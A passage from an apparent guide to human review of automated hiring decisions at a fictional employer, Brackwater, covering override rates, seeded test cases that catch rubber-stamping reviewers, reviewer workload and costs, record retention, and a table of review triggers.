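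Brackwater can let one person overturn a rejection because the reviewer is only giving out an interview, in which Samira has to meet the same standard as everyone else. Hoffman found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, but those managers were giving out jobs. Hoffman and colleagues mention limiting the number of exceptions as a possible compromise. A limit makes no sense for corrected facts, because if the software misreads 90 CVs, Brackwater needs 90 corrections. For overrides that rest on judgement, Brackwater can use results instead of a quota. If fewer than one in five of the people a reviewer puts through on judgement turn out to be able, her overrides cost more than they save, and she should see those results and discuss them with someone. This also gives reviewers the feedback that the European professionals said they lacked.

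Gaudeul and colleagues found that deciders overrode the fair tool partly to suit their own preferences, and recommend "oversight of the overriding". Brackwater already compares groups in the recruiters' own decisions. It should also compare how often reviewers rescue people from each group, since a team that rescues 10% of the rejected men whose applications it reads and 4% of the rejected women may be adding a gap that the tool didn't have.

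### Reading an override rate

An employer that reports only that its reviewers override 1% of decisions gives very little information, because the right rate depends on the cases reviewed. About half of applicants who score 0.50 on a calibrated tool are able. If the tool would advance all of them, careful reviewers will overturn about half of those decisions, and a 1% rate would be alarming. Brackwater's random sample suggested that 4% of confidently rejected applicants were able, so careful reviewers would overturn about 4% of those rejections.

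The number of chances to override matters too. Suppose two recruiters each fill five posts from 20 applicants, and each hires two yellow applicants and three green ones. The first had ten green and ten yellow applicants, and the second had 18 green and two yellow. Hoffman and colleagues count one exception for each pair of a hired yellow and an unhired green, then divide by the largest number possible. The first recruiter made 2 × 7 = 14 exceptions out of a possible 5 × 10 = 50, or 28%. The second made 2 × 15 = 30 out of a possible 30, or 100%, because she hired every yellow applicant she had. A simple count of yellow hires would be two for both recruiters.

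A rate near zero is the hardest to interpret. Either the tool is right about nearly all the cases, or the reviewers are approving its decisions without checking them. The employer can find out by mixing seeded test cases, applications with a known answer, in with the real ones. Wilson's unqualified fifth candidate worked this way. Participants chose that person in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%, and the researchers discarded those rounds because the participants evidently hadn't been paying attention. An employer whose reviewers fail such tests can have somebody else redo their decisions.

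Brackwater makes its test cases from old applications with the names changed, choosing ones where it knows the right decision from interviews. In half of them the tool made a mistake, as it did with Daniel's one-year helpline job. In the other half the tool was right, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get full marks. Reviewers know that some cases are tests but not which ones, and the system must not send messages about the test cases.

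| Override rate | Result on the test cases | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reviewers catch most mistakes | The tool is right about most of these cases | Carry on |
| Low | Reviewers miss most mistakes | Rubber-stamping | Repeat their recent reviews with other people, and allow more time |
| High | Reviewers catch most mistakes and leave correct outputs alone | The tool is faulty | Hold rejections and look for a common cause |
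| High | Reviewers also overturn correct outputs | Reviewers are applying criteria of their own | Retrain them, and require a second reviewer for every override |

Each of eight reviewers gets ten test cases, five with mistakes. If the team catches 32 of the 40 mistakes, its rate is 80%, with a margin of about 12 percentage points. Five mistakes are too few to judge one person, so Brackwater combines each reviewer's results from two campaigns. Someone who catches 80% of mistakes on average will find five or fewer out of ten only about 3% of the time, and someone who catches 30% on average will find six or more about 5% of the time. Ten cases with mistakes will therefore distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, but not a good reviewer from a slightly better one.

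Test cases measure whether reviewers catch known kinds of mistakes, but Brackwater needs a trial to learn whether reviews lead to better choices. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, has a design it could copy. In one of the study's two experiments, all candidates took an AI interview, but only a randomly chosen group of recruiters saw the resulting reports. The hiring managers who then interviewed the candidates saw no reports and didn't know about the experiment. Brackwater could hide the score throughout for a random half of its 900 band cases and show it at step 4 for the others. If reviewers advance 180 people from each half, and 75% of one group and 65% of the other pass a blind interview, the difference is just large enough to be statistically significant.

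Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. For Brackwater, that would mean fixing the reviews or buying a better tool, and treating the decisions as automated until it had done so.

### 1,200 cases in 240 hours

Brackwater's campaign sends 900 band cases, 150 triggered cases and 150 sampled rejections to people. Recruiters who use the form need about 12 minutes per review, less than the 20 estimated earlier, so the 1,200 cases take 240 hours. That is five days' work for eight reviewers at six hours a day. Each reviewer handles 30 cases a day, which is a full workload.

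That leaves out some of the work. Giving the sampled applicants the 20-minute interview from the calibration trial instead of a file review adds 20 hours. About 100 second opinions add another 20 hours, and 80 test cases add 16. The total is 296 hours, so Brackwater needs ten reviewers for the week, or eight for slightly more than six days. Faster reviews would also justify a wider band, but Brackwater set its marks before the campaign opened and keeps them.

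Cutting each review from 12 minutes to three would bring the 1,200 cases down to 60 hours of work, which two people could finish in a week. In the calibration trial, 32 of the 80 people in the band were able. Suppose the same share of the 900 applicants in the band are able, which is 360 people, and that reviewers' error rate rises from 10% at 12 minutes to 30% at three.

| | 12 minutes each | 3 minutes each |
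|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time for the 900 band cases | 180 hours (£5,400) | 45 hours (£1,350) |
| Able people rejected | 36 | 108 |
| Unsuitable people advanced | 54 | 162 |
| Cost of the mistakes | £9,900 | £29,700 |

The shorter reviews save £4,050 in wages and add £19,800 in mistakes. The 30% is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because each extra percentage point of mistakes costs £990 and the three-minute review is worthwhile only if it adds no more than about four points. Brackwater can measure the increase with its test cases before it decides. Three minutes is also hard to defend as proper consideration, because a reviewer who spends them reading the CV has no time left to compare the fields or write a reason.

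If Brackwater can spare only four reviewers, it has 120 hours of review time and must prioritise. The 150 triggered cases (30 hours) come first, because each contains a specific sign of a mistake and some of the applicants are in the middle of a test or waiting for a reply. Within these, reviewers should take accommodation requests first, then disputes and requests for a person, then the rest, oldest first. The 150 sampled interviews (50 hours) come next, because 2,950 rejections stay on hold until those interviews are finished. The remaining 40 hours cover 200 band cases. Reviewers should start with applicants who score about 0.20, where an automatic decision in either direction costs the most (£40 on average), and work outwards.

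The other 700 applicants stay on hold until the following week, and Brackwater tells them so. It could clear the backlog by deciding on the score alone, but those would be automated decisions, with the notices and rights that go with them. Next time it should check how many reviewers it has before it sets the band.

### What to record, and for how long

The ICO found that employers could not consistently demonstrate how they had reduced the risk of managers relying too much on scores when applications were numerous. The managers may have been careful, but without records nobody could tell. For each reviewed case Brackwater keeps:

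- the original application, the extracted fields, the score and the version identifier;
- the trigger, and the times at which the hold began and ended;
- the reviewer's first decision, the final one and the reason for any change;
- the times at which the reviewer opened and closed the case;
- any second opinion, and the message to the applicant.

Medical information stays in the accommodation contact's separate file. Brackwater also keeps its reviewers' training records and test-case results. According to Seyfarth, Colorado's August draft required employers to document the reviewer's qualifications, the evidence considered, the outcome and a written justification. The list above covers all four if the reviewer copies the relevant lines of the application into the form.

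An employer that recruits in both California, where the California Civil Rights Council's minimum is four years, and Colorado, where the act sets three, can avoid sorting its files by keeping all records from both states for four years. It shouldn't apply the four-year period to British or German applicants without a reason, because UK and EU data protection law sets no fixed period but doesn't let employers keep personal data for longer than they need it.

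The records can also count against an employer, since an applicant's lawyer could point to a log of three-minute reviews or to a reviewer who missed every test case. Without records, though, the employer has no evidence that a person made the decision.

### All the triggers

The deadlines below are Brackwater's own, in working days, except where the table names a law. "The controller" is the person who can stop the tool and who isn't responsible for filling the vacancies.

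| Trigger | Hold | Reviewer | Deadline | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the review band, or repeated scores on both sides of a mark | The decision | One reviewer; a second before rejecting anyone at 0.60 or above | 5 days | A decision with a reason that points to the application |
| Applicant disputes a fact | The rejection; if it has gone out, reopen the application | A recruiter who can correct the record | Reopen the same day; decide in 5 days | The record is right, the tool has scored it again and the applicant knows the result |
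| Applicant contests the judgement or asks for a person | The rejection; if it has gone out, reopen the application | Someone who took no part in the first decision and doesn't see the score | 5 days; Colorado allows 10 calendar days to confirm and 45 to finish | The applicant has a decision and specific reasons |
| Failed extraction, or more than five unexplained years | The rejection | One reviewer | 2 days | Correct values and a new score |
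| Missing or unverified item that could move the score across a mark | The rejection | One reviewer | 5 days for the applicant to reply, then a reminder and 3 more | The item arrives, or the reviewer decides on the rest |
| Conflicting sources, suspected false identity or hidden text | The decision | One reviewer; two before a rejection for dishonesty | 5 days | The applicant's explanation or identity check settles it, or two people agree on written evidence |
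| Accommodation request, disclosed condition that affects the format, or a fault with assistive technology | The clock, the score and any rejection | The accommodation contact, then an assessor who doesn't know the reason | Reply within 1 day | The applicant finishes a test of the same skill in a format that works |
| Application mentions illness | The rejection | One reviewer | 5 days | A decision that doesn't count the illness |
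| Known weakness of the tool, such as foreign qualifications | The rejection | One reviewer | 5 days | A decision with a reason that points to the application |
| Random sample of automatic rejections | All automatic rejections | Interviewers who can't see the scores | 5 days | The share of able people is within the limit that Brackwater set in advance; if not, a larger sample |
| Three overrides with the same cause | Every rejection that the fault could affect | The controller | 5 days | Brackwater has found, corrected and rescored everyone affected |
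| Version not on the approved list | All rejections by that version | The controller | 5 days | Approval or a roll-back, and a look-back at earlier decisions |
| Test applications cross the pass mark more often than usual, or the share of applicants who pass shifts | All rejections | The controller | 5 days | Brackwater knows whether the tool or the applicants changed, and has fixed any fault |
| Impact ratio below 0.8 with *z* of 3 or more | All rejections at that stage | The controller, with someone who knows the job | Before any rejection goes out | Evidence that the job requires the criterion, or a tool without it |
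| Only one of those two limits crossed | The rejections under review | Recruiters, for a low ratio; someone who knows the job, for a high *z* | Before any rejection goes out | Reviewed cases from both groups, or a check that the criterion predicts performance |
| Reviewer misses most of the seeded mistakes | That reviewer's unsent decisions | A different reviewer | 2 days | The second reviewer has redone the cases, and the first has passed a new test |
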